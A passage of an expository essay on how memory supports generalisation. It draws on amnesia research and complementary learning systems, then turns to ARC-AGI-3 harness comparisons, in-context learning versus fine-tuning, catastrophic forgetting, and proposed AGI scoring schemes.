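Palmeri and Flanery found a serious problem with the dot experiment. In *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training*, they told students that dot patterns had flashed on a screen too quickly for them to notice, although none had been shown. The students then took Knowlton and Squire's tests. Their recognition was at chance, since they had seen no patterns to recognise, but they classified 60.4% of the patterns correctly, almost exactly the patients' score.

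They could do this because the category members in the test resemble one another and the random patterns do not. Someone using ordinary working memory can notice this after a few trials. Flanery, who knew how the test worked but had not seen the patterns, scored 81.3% over ten sessions. The patients may therefore have learned the category during the test. That would still be generalisation, but it would not show that they had retained anything from training. Whether the letter-string experiment has the same weakness depends on how much people can learn from the test strings themselves.

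In *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, Nosofsky and Zaki argue against separate systems. They propose that a single store of examples can explain both scores if the patients' memories are less distinct. A less distinct memory makes it hard to recognise an exact pattern, but may still be good enough to tell which patterns are roughly similar. When they weakened healthy people's memories by making them wait before the test, the results were close to those of the patients. E.P.'s performance is harder to explain this way, because he classified patterns at a normal level with no measurable recognition at all. Palmeri and Flanery's result suggests an explanation, since he may not have needed the training.

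Results differ for harder categories. The patients in *Memory Processes in Classification Learning* did as well as controls on dot patterns but were severely impaired at learning to tell apart paintings by three Italian Renaissance artists. According to *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning*, patients also do worse when they learn two categories of dot patterns instead of one, and they can learn to classify faces but not scenes. Rats with hippocampal damage are worse at classifying what they see.

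Yet *Amnesic Patients Show Superior Generalization in Category Learning* (2016) reports that nine patients learned two categories about as well as nine controls and then did better on heavily distorted new examples. An older model of the hippocampus had predicted such an advantage. Blurred memories might also produce it, because a distorted pattern would then seem closer to the ones a patient had studied. The groups were small, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

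Patients with amnesia also differ in which parts of the brain are damaged. Hopkins (2004) points out that in a related experiment on learning from uncertain feedback, brain scans had confirmed hippocampal damage in only three of the eight patients. Normal learning in such a group is therefore weaker evidence about the hippocampus than it seems. Together, the category experiments show that amnesia leaves some generalisation intact, but they are poor evidence that generalisation needs no memory of examples.

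### When the right answer depends on what else is there

The dot patterns test similarity. The argument from context is about cases where the same thing calls for different responses in different contexts, and patients with hippocampal damage do have trouble with such cases.

In *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, people played weather forecasters and learned which arrangements of shapes meant sun or rain. For example, a triangle on the left always meant sun, and one on the right always meant rain. A square meant sun when it appeared with a star and rain when it appeared with an ellipse. Neither shape predicted the weather by itself. The patients were worse at learning both sorts of rule.

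The context was on the screen in this experiment, so nobody had to remember an earlier event to know which rule applied. The patients had difficulty learning the rule itself. This complicates the argument, in which memory is mainly a way to find out about a hidden context. The hippocampus may also help people learn that one visible detail changes the meaning of another.

Hidden context matters more in sequences. Suppose a light moves between positions, and its next position can be predicted from its current and previous positions together, but not from the current one alone. To predict it, a person has to remember where the light was before. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage* reports that earlier studies found that people with damage to the region around the hippocampus had trouble learning such sequences, even when they were learning without trying to. The damage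 often extended beyond the hippocampus, so it is unclear which damaged area was responsible.

### Children who forget events but learn facts

The most striking evidence against a simple dependence on episodic memory comes from children. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem et al., 1997) describes three young people with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain. One was injured at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events, but they attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

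Three cases is a small sample, but Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin later reported on 11 patients who had been deprived of oxygen around birth or during childhood. Their episodic memory was severely impaired while their semantic memory was relatively well preserved, whatever their age at the time of injury. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes the puzzle of how patients can forget the events of their lives but still form knowledge that generalises across them.

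It is less clear how much the hippocampus contributed to that knowledge. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a critical review, notes that the first three patients had hippocampal volumes between 43% and 61% of the average in healthy people. Some tissue remained, though the review mentions a suggestion that losing about 40% of the volume may mean losing nearly all the neurons.

School and language also involve a lot of repetition. A child hears the same word in hundreds of conversations and can learn what it means without remembering any of them. The children are strong evidence that broad knowledge does not require normal episodic memory. But their success at school does not show whether they could act on something they heard once, like the manager's warning about the lamp.

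### A fast store and a slow learner

In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed the theory of *complementary learning systems* to explain why the brain has two kinds of memory. The hippocampus quickly stores particular experiences, and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gradually learns what they have in common. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* attributes this division to a trade-off in neural networks between learning new things quickly and preserving what the network already knows.

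A single number is enough to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that an employee's estimate of the chance that a broken lamp calls for a replacement is 1. Each new case moves the estimate by a fraction *r* of the difference between the estimate and what happened:

new estimate = old estimate + *r* × (what happened − old estimate).

Monday's warning counts as 0. If *r* is 0.01, it lowers the estimate only to 0.99, so she will still send the lamp on Tuesday. If *r* is 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.1 and she gets this lamp right. But if she uses one estimate for all lamps, she will also refuse replacements for the safe ones. Keeping a separate record of the warning avoids both mistakes.

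In the theory, lasting knowledge can also come from a fast store. The hippocampus repeatedly reactivates its stored experiences, and the neocortex learns a little from each repetition. At an *r* of 0.01, it would take 69 repetitions of the warning to halve the estimate. Mixing these repetitions with memories of other lamps would stop the new lesson from overwriting the old ones. Recordings in animals provide some evidence for this. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes how cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places repeat their activity patterns at higher speed during rest.

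Kumaran, McClelland and Demis Hassabis updated the theory in 2016. Newer research suggests that the hippocampus is itself capable of some abstraction, so the division of labour between the two systems may be more a matter of degree than in the original theory.

### When transferring a memory does harm

In the standard account, the brain eventually transfers memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex, and generalisation improves as it does. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) argues that this transfer can harm generalisation when experience is noisy. The paper presents a mathematical theory with simulations and does not test it on people or animals.

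Their model has a "teacher" that stands for the environment, a "student" for the neocortex and a "notebook" for the hippocampus. The notebook stores each experience immediately and replays it to the student, which slowly adjusts its weights. In the main simulations, the student had 100 inputs and the notebook held 100 experiences. When the teacher was perfectly predictable, more replay always improved the student's predictions for new cases. With some noise, the predictions improved at first and then got worse, because the student had begun to learn noise specific to the stored experiences. In a very noisy environment, any transfer from the notebook to the student could make the predictions worse.

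A simpler case shows why. A learner has to estimate an unknown quantity that is 0 on average and has a variance of 1. It makes one observation, which includes random noise with a variance of *n*. If its estimate is a fraction *a* of what it observed, its expected squared error is

(1 − a)² + a²n.

The first term is the part of the truth it fails to learn, and the second is the noise it takes in. The error is smallest when *a* is 1 ÷ (1 + n). The table uses the same three signal-to-noise ratios as Sun and colleagues.

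| Signal-to-noise ratio | Error if it learns nothing | Error if it copies everything | Best fraction to copy | Error at that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In the last row, copying everything is 20 times worse than learning nothing. Copying 5% still helps the learner slightly in this small example, but in Sun and colleagues' simulation even a little transfer could make things worse.

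According to one theory, the brain transfers a memory only as far as this helps generalisation. For example, a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father should learn that strawberries taste sweet, but not that they match her father's shirt. The colour of the shirt can remain part of her episodic memory of the day. Some predictable facts are arbitrary, such as the name of France's capital, and under the theory the brain should transfer those in full.

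A relevant feature that the student cannot observe has the same effect as noise. Refunds for one model of lamp look like random exceptions to a slow learner that doesn't know about Monday's warning. If it can identify the context, it can predict the exceptions and safely learn from them. This suggests that contextual inference helps a learner decide what to generalise from, as well as which response to use.

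The theory predicts that hippocampal damage should erase memories of unpredictable things, whether old or new, but spare older memories of predictable things. It could therefore explain why patients differ so much in how far back their amnesia goes. Sun and colleagues call this match with past experiments "intriguing but inconclusive", because nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of an arbitrary experience. A direct test would vary predictability and see which memories the brain transfers. They also admit that the brain may use a cruder rule, such as transferring whatever happens most often.

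### From brains to machines

The experiments support some steps of the argument from context more than others. The children with amnesia clearly reuse what they have learned, which is consistent with the first step, but what they reuse is general knowledge. The second step, that one input can call for different responses, is true of the reaching and weather tasks because the researchers designed them that way. Brain experiments cannot show how often it is true of ordinary work, which would require studying jobs.

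COIN is the best support for the third step, at least for movement, because people's behaviour changed with the evidence about the context. In the channel, people could not tell from the present input which push to expect, which is the condition the fourth step requires. The fifth step holds only if "memory" includes running estimates and slowly acquired knowledge. Episodic memory seems most useful for events that happen once and matter later, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

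Even a firm result about people would not establish what a machine needs. An injury to the hippocampus shows how a human brain functions without a part that the rest of it evolved to work with, but a machine built differently may not need that part. COIN, for example, is a computer program that can infer contexts without a hippocampus or any record of single events.

Unlike a brain, a computer can also store an exact copy of every message it receives, and developers can retrain a model on old and new data together. The mathematics still applies to machines, however. A network that learns quickly by changing shared weights risks overwriting what it learned earlier, and one that learns the noise in its data will predict new cases worse. A model with fixed weights avoids both problems during use, but only because what it learns then doesn't change the weights.

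## Controlled experiments on AI systems

Researchers can do something close to erasing an AI system's recent memory, testing the system, and then restoring the memory, which they cannot do with a person. This is possible because they control what the harness passes to the model at each step and can start every run from the same weights. The best-known results come from ARC-AGI, the series of tests that Chollet began with his 2019 paper, and include the large gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores with two different harnesses.

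### Puzzles with a new rule each time

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, each first grid might contain several scattered shapes, and each second grid only the largest of them. Most people would then copy the largest shape in the new grid, even if they had never seen a shape like it.

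*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the third version, reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for such a puzzle. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, require more reasoning steps and take about five minutes. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to earlier ones does not help. The rules require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. ARC Prize keeps the puzzles used for official scoring private.

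The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of ready-made operations. In the 2024 competition, one system scored 53.5% using *test-time training*, which is brief training on a puzzle's examples before answering it. Language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training data. Models that reason step by step do much better.

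The knowledge stored in a model's weights is evidently not enough to solve these puzzles. But the puzzles require little memory during use, since the grids given to the solver contain all the evidence about the rule.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. AI models are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. The picture changes only when the player acts, so fast reactions give no advantage.

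The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Suppose a player discovers on the first level that pushing a yellow block opens a gate. If it needs this rule again on the fourth level, the screen will not show it. ARC Prize's software for mapping the games also tracks a "hidden state", so the picture evidently does not always contain everything that matters. An ideal player therefore has to use its history, as in the decision problems of Ghosh and colleagues.

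An earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), listed memory among the new abilities that the games would require. The final paper lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, but not memory. A player could hardly do any of these four things without remembering what it had already tried.

The designers also had to decide when a game counts as new. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined. If each separate program has 1,000 lines, the games fail the test when a joint program needs 1,000 lines or fewer. Games can pass and still have a lot in common. Two games whose programs share 800 lines would pass, because the joint program would have 1,200.

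ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

### Scoring against people

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. For each level that an AI completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among the test players who completed that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human figure to save money. The maximum score for a level is 115%, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result.

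Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose people need 10 actions for every level, and an AI takes 10, 20, 20 and 40 on the first four and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0. The weighted sum is 2.5 out of 15, so the AI gets about 17% for the game even though it completed four of the five levels.

A game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished all its levels, so when ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it does not mean that every person can. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The human figure also leaves out anyone who gave up on a level.

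At launch, the best score on the private games was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, all under ARC Prize's standard conditions. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to score 100% and that ARC Prize had confirmed the result. The article did not name the harness.

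The score doesn't account for computation. Only moves count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. Astra was efficient in that it needed little experience of each game, but running it at maximum effort with the harness that gave it the higher scores cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 a game before bonuses.

### One model with two harnesses

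GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, whose staff examined the model's attempts and published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Before each move, Sol reasoned in private text, which the official harness deleted after the move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

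The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. One picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 pictures, while some games produce hundreds.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its version of the harness kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method called *compaction*. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to work out the game again.

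ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison on the private games. The "Standard" harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

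| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely reported figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each column, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap between the columns is about 36 points. At that setting, Astra with the adapter also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

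The weights were the same in both columns, so the gap must come from what reached the model at each step. This is good evidence that an AI in an unfamiliar environment does better when it keeps more of what it has worked out. But memory was not enough, since Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3% on the easier public games.

Because the score is squared, the gap may also look larger than the difference in play. If Astra had finished every level on the standard harness with the same efficiency, a score of 62.7% would mean that it took about 26% more actions than people did. The same total could also come from playing some levels very well and failing others.

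### Why the comparison is not clean

The adapter changes several things at once. It keeps private reasoning and summarises long histories, and its developer designed both features for its own models. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness tests them in conditions they were not trained for. Some of the gap may reflect that mismatch rather than the general value of memory.

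The row for no reasoning effort suggests that preserved reasoning is not the whole explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort on the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort on the standard harness by 34 points. With no reasoning effort, the model should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve. The handling of the rest of its history may therefore have mattered more, though ARC Prize has not separated the two effects.

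In the standard column, Astra surprisingly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model that cannot think in private thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness carries forward. Low effort would then have moved some of Astra's thinking out of the reply and into private reasoning, which the harness deleted. This is a guess, but comparing the notes from the two runs could test it.

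A cleaner test would compare four versions of the harness, covering every combination of keeping or deleting the reasoning and summarising or dropping old material. OpenAI reports that summarising old material (compaction) improved results beyond what retained reasoning achieved alone, but gives exact scores only for both changes together.

The two organisations also disagree about which conditions are fair. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which leaves the model to decide what to write down. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers use. Choosing what to record is a real ability, and Astra was good at it. One of its notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing.

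The comparison with people favours OpenAI's view, since the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move. But they also had no scratch pad or exact record of the game, so neither harness gives a model quite the same memory as a person taking the test.

### Other harnesses and the trouble with pictures

Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run short programs to search its own history of moves. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another public game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The researchers had seen three of the games while building it, and ARC Prize concluded that a hand-made harness can give a model its designers' strategies without making the model better at new games.

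Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If the claim is right, the effect of the harness is not limited to OpenAI's models. But the figure is the vendor's own and presumably comes from the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private. Any developer can reach 100% on the public games by replaying a human's moves, as ARC Prize demonstrated with its own harness.

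Models might also do badly because they have trouble seeing the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, in which short strings replace the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps a level, compared with 47 for people. An earlier preview of the same model had scored 0.40% on the private games.

The *DiG-bench* comparison is rough, since the text games only imitate the originals. ARC Prize also argues that the pictures are not the obstacle, because models with the right harness solve games in the same format. The two findings may be compatible if memory is part of the explanation. A short string takes up far less of the context window than 4,096 cells, so a model that plays in text can fit much more of the game in its context.

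### The context window against the weights

The harness experiments change how much of its past a model can use. Other experiments keep the information the same and change where the model holds it. A developer can put new facts into the context window, or into the weights by *fine-tuning* (training a finished model further on a small set of examples).

Lampinen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They built data sets of new facts to keep them separate from what the models had learned in their original training. They gave large models part of each data set, either in the context window or by fine-tuning, and then asked questions that required different kinds of generalisation. Fine-tuned models often generalised surprisingly narrowly, and models could generalise better from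 the context window in some cases.

Reversing a statement is a simple example. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the sentence "The Velda lamp comes from Orrin". This makes "Orrin" more likely after "The Velda lamp comes from", but it doesn't necessarily make "the Velda lamp" more likely when somebody asks what Orrin makes. If the sentence is in the context window, the model can answer both who makes the lamp and what Orrin makes.

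The problem grows quickly when a model has to combine facts. Nine statements are enough to rank ten lamps by brightness if each compares two lamps that are next to each other in the ranking. Ten lamps form 45 pairs, so the model has to infer the other 36 comparisons. For 100 lamps, 99 statements determine all 4,950 comparisons. A model can infer any of these when all 99 statements are in its context window, but if the statements are only in its weights, it may be able to recall each one and still fail to combine them.

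Lampinen and colleagues found a partial remedy. They had a model draw inferences from the facts in its context window and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation on their data sets and on other benchmarks. For the ten lamps, this would mean training on some of the 36 missing comparisons as well as the nine statements. The method works best if the added inferences include the ones needed later, but nobody can list every use of a large body of facts in advance.

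This partly supports Newman's doubt that a fact stored in the weights is always available when it is relevant. It does not show that the context window is the better memory overall, because a fact learned through fine-tuning remains after the session ends.

### Learning something before it is useful

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day. Another found none for the first six days and seemed to learn little. After these rats found food on the seventh day, they almost immediately began making far fewer wrong turns. They had apparently been learning the maze before they had a use for it, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

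Lampinen and colleagues apply the idea to machines in *Latent learning* (2025). They argue that what a system learns in its weights can be tied to the task or format in which the experience came, whereas episodic memory lets the system reuse the experience for something else. Suppose a network learns to decide refunds from 500 order forms, each with 20 fields, and the right decision depends on three of them. Training rewards the network for using those three, but not for keeping the other 17 in a usable form. If the shop later discovers that one warehouse has been damaging its stock, the warehouse field, one of the 17, becomes relevant. A system that had stored the forms could look up that field.

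To test this, the researchers gave a model an "oracle" that always retrieved the relevant past episodes and put them in its context window. The model then generalised better on many of the tasks where learning in the weights alone had failed. It had to learn how to use the retrieved episodes, which it did from training examples in which using earlier information helped.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the argument from context to memory, because the only thing the model gained was access to particular past events. But the oracle supplies the right memory, and finding it is the hardest part of the problem. The result shows how much a well-chosen memory helps a system but does not show how the system could choose it.

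### Learning without overwriting

A system that learned on the job by updating its weights would not have to search for its memories. The main obstacle is that new learning can overwrite old knowledge in the same weights, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

A network with two weights is enough to demonstrate this. The network's output for a broken lamp is *s*, or *s* + *m* if the lamp is on the recall list. An output of 1 means a replacement and 0 means a refund. The network starts with *s* = 1 and *m* = 0, so it replaces every lamp. The shop then trains it only on the recalled lamp, until the output for that lamp is 0. Both weights contributed equally to the error, so ordinary training lowers them equally.

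| What the shop does | *s* | *m* | Recalled lamp (should be 0) | Other lamps (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trains on the recalled lamp alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mixes in examples of other lamps | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lets *s* change ten times more slowly than *m* | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |

After the usual training, the network handles the recalled lamp correctly but no longer handles the others correctly, even though the training included nothing new about them. Mixing in old examples fixes this, but only if the shop has kept them. Letting *s* change slowly nearly fixes it without any old examples, but also makes the network slow to learn a new rule that does apply to every lamp.

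In November 2025, researchers at Google described Nested Learning, a design that treats a model as a set of nested learning processes, each updating at its own rate, so that some parts adapt to the latest input while others retain older knowledge. The researchers reported that a test model called Hope did better than standard designs at predicting text and at finding facts in long documents. A memory that supports these skills is useful, but neither skill requires a system to learn a job over months.

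Test-time training, the technique from the 2024 ARC competition, also changes weights during use. In 2025 a team from Nvidia used it to win the next competition, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model that had also been trained on artificial puzzles. Such systems usually discard the changes after each puzzle, which preserves the model's earlier knowledge but means that it retains nothing from the puzzles it solves.

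A few entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* carry forward more of what they learn. One, from May 2026, keeps its updated weights from game to game and has a reported score of 63.1% on the public set. Another, called Continual Harness, rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills based on its past play, and has a reported score of 20.5%. ARC Prize also adapted an agent with memory and code tools to the games, but it scored only 5.2%.

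These figures are weak evidence of which method is better, since the entries may use different models and ARC Prize does not normally check what others submit. They also leave out the most important comparison, between the same agent with its learning on and off. The Memory Company did make that comparison when it tested agents with and without a store of rules, but only the agents' notes changed, not their weights.

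### Practice and the length of the test

None of these designs can show how a model became good at ARC-AGI, though practice on similar tasks probably explains part of the performance on the earlier versions. When ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle written as numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colour code, but ARC Prize had not told the model the code or the name of the test. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC-AGI data.

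Keeping the official puzzles private does not fully prevent this. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. If the invented puzzles cover enough of the same range, the official ones will no longer be very new to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this has happened with the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally".

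The third version is harder to practise for, because its private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. But Astra came out about six months after the public games did, and outsiders cannot inspect its training data, so they cannot tell from its scores whether it worked out a new kind of problem or had already played many games of that kind. In Chollet's terms, practice would raise the model's priors and lower the difficulty of the generalisation, so the same score would be evidence of less intelligence.

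Practice is a weaker objection to the comparison between harnesses, because both harnesses used the same model weights, so any practice was common to both. Practice could even have made memory look less important than it is, because a model that already knows the usual rules has less to discover and remember. But practice under one set of conditions could also have helped the model more with one harness than with the other.

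The games are also short, with a median attempt by human testers of 7.4 minutes, and each has a definite goal and rules that never change at random. ARC Prize itself writes that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. TecStudio's article on the model that scored 100% includes anecdotal complaints from users that the model gets stuck in loops on long tasks.

Each official game starts afresh, so the memory that made such a difference to Astra had to last only until the game ended, and the expert that forgets overnight could score 100%. To find out whether a system has kept anything, a tester would have to run it in a new session the next day and check whether it plays the same games better than an identical copy that has never seen them.

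## Judging released systems against the definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to be at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It lists tasks for checking this, including some that test memory the next day. In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and neither model got any points for storing new memories.

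### Ten abilities at ten points each

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it from more than a century of test results by finding which scores tend to rise and fall together, and most major IQ tests now follow it to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. They left out physical skills. They also left out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

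Some definitions specify tasks but no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand and others can dispute the grades. Some of the tasks do, however, come with a benchmark and a pass mark. In geometry, for example, a system needs more than 95% on a published set of problems. Developers may have trained their models on such problems, so graders should also test systems on reworded versions.

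| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
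| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge quickly and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and videos | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, with 19 of these from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Neither long-term memory score changed. On retrieval, both models could quickly produce ideas from what they knew, but they scored nothing for accuracy, which requires a system to invent fewer than 5% of its answers on a test of factual questions without internet access. One sample question is about how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place.

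One of the reasoning tasks, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, is close to contextual inference. A player sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the player has to notice that the old response no longer works. GPT-5 scored nothing on this task, but it is worth only 1% of the total, so a system could reach 99% without passing it.

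### Tasks with a two-day delay

The storage tasks all involve a delay. A tester might describe several fictional people to the AI, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask which of them is a botanist. In other tasks, the AI has to recall a film, a phone number or a 3,000-word story, summarise last week's conversations with a user, or carry out a data-cleaning procedure the user taught it a week ago. The tester must ask in a new session, so the material is no longer in the context window, and must switch off external tools such as internet search.

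Many well-educated adults would fail some of these tasks. In one, the AI sees a list of 10 to 20 words and must recall at least 90% of them two days later, with hardly any wrong additions. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, which is more than having a degree.

Without the rule about new sessions, a long context window could meet much of the memory requirement. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read 480,000 words in two days, which would fit in a context window of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A year of reading at that rate would come to about 88 million words, too many for that window.

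Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of the context window a "capability contortion", meaning that a strength masks a weakness. They object that it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and does not work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. They consider searching a database another contortion, because it hides the model's inability to reliably recall what is in its weights and its lack of a lasting record of its own experience. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system works.

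Their argument about cost is good, but it doesn't show that notes don't count as memory at all. If a system answers every question about last week correctly, it seems odd to give it zero because it looked the answers up. The case for internal memory is stronger when nothing prompts the system to check its notes, as with the employee who has to connect an ordinary complaint with Monday's warning about the lamp.

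### Ninety per cent without storage

The total score is a simple average, so a system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storage would get (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and warn that a form of amnesia would severely limit such a system. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total.

With a geometric mean, high scores in other areas would not make up for a zero. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The table shows the two kinds of mean for a system with full marks in everything except storage.

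| Storage score | Simple average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, but it can be high even when one score is barely above zero. A system whose storage score improved from 0% to 1% would jump from 0% to 63% overall, though for practical purposes it would still have amnesia.

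Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that combines many kinds of mean. If *s* stands for the score on each ability, then

M(p) = (average of *s*^p)^(1/p).

When *p* is 1, M(p) is the simple average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. Fourati gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, using a set of scores that put GPT-5 at 58% instead of 57%. The system that scored 90% with no storage would get about 38%.

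These results depend on how zero scores are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which raises GPT-5's mean from 0 to 16%. Using one thousandth instead would give 31%, and one billionth would give 8%, and no measurement of GPT-5 could show which of these figures is right.

Fourati also considers a hypothetical model that is identical to GPT-5 except for a storage score of 30%. Its simple average is three points higher, at 61%, but its geometric mean rises to about 55%. If the geometric mean is the right measure, developers would gain much more from modest progress on memory than from further progress in mathematics.

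Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages from two such different tests to match. The argument about jobs is better. A clerk who is brilliant at arithmetic but cannot remember any customer is not an average clerk, because the work needs both abilities at once.

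### Objections to the weights and the tests

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight. Reynolds considers storage more basic than speed, because a slow system can still learn, but one that cannot store anything new cannot build on its experience. The paper proposes weights based partly on how strongly each ability is linked to general intelligence in people, and partly on which abilities depend on which others.

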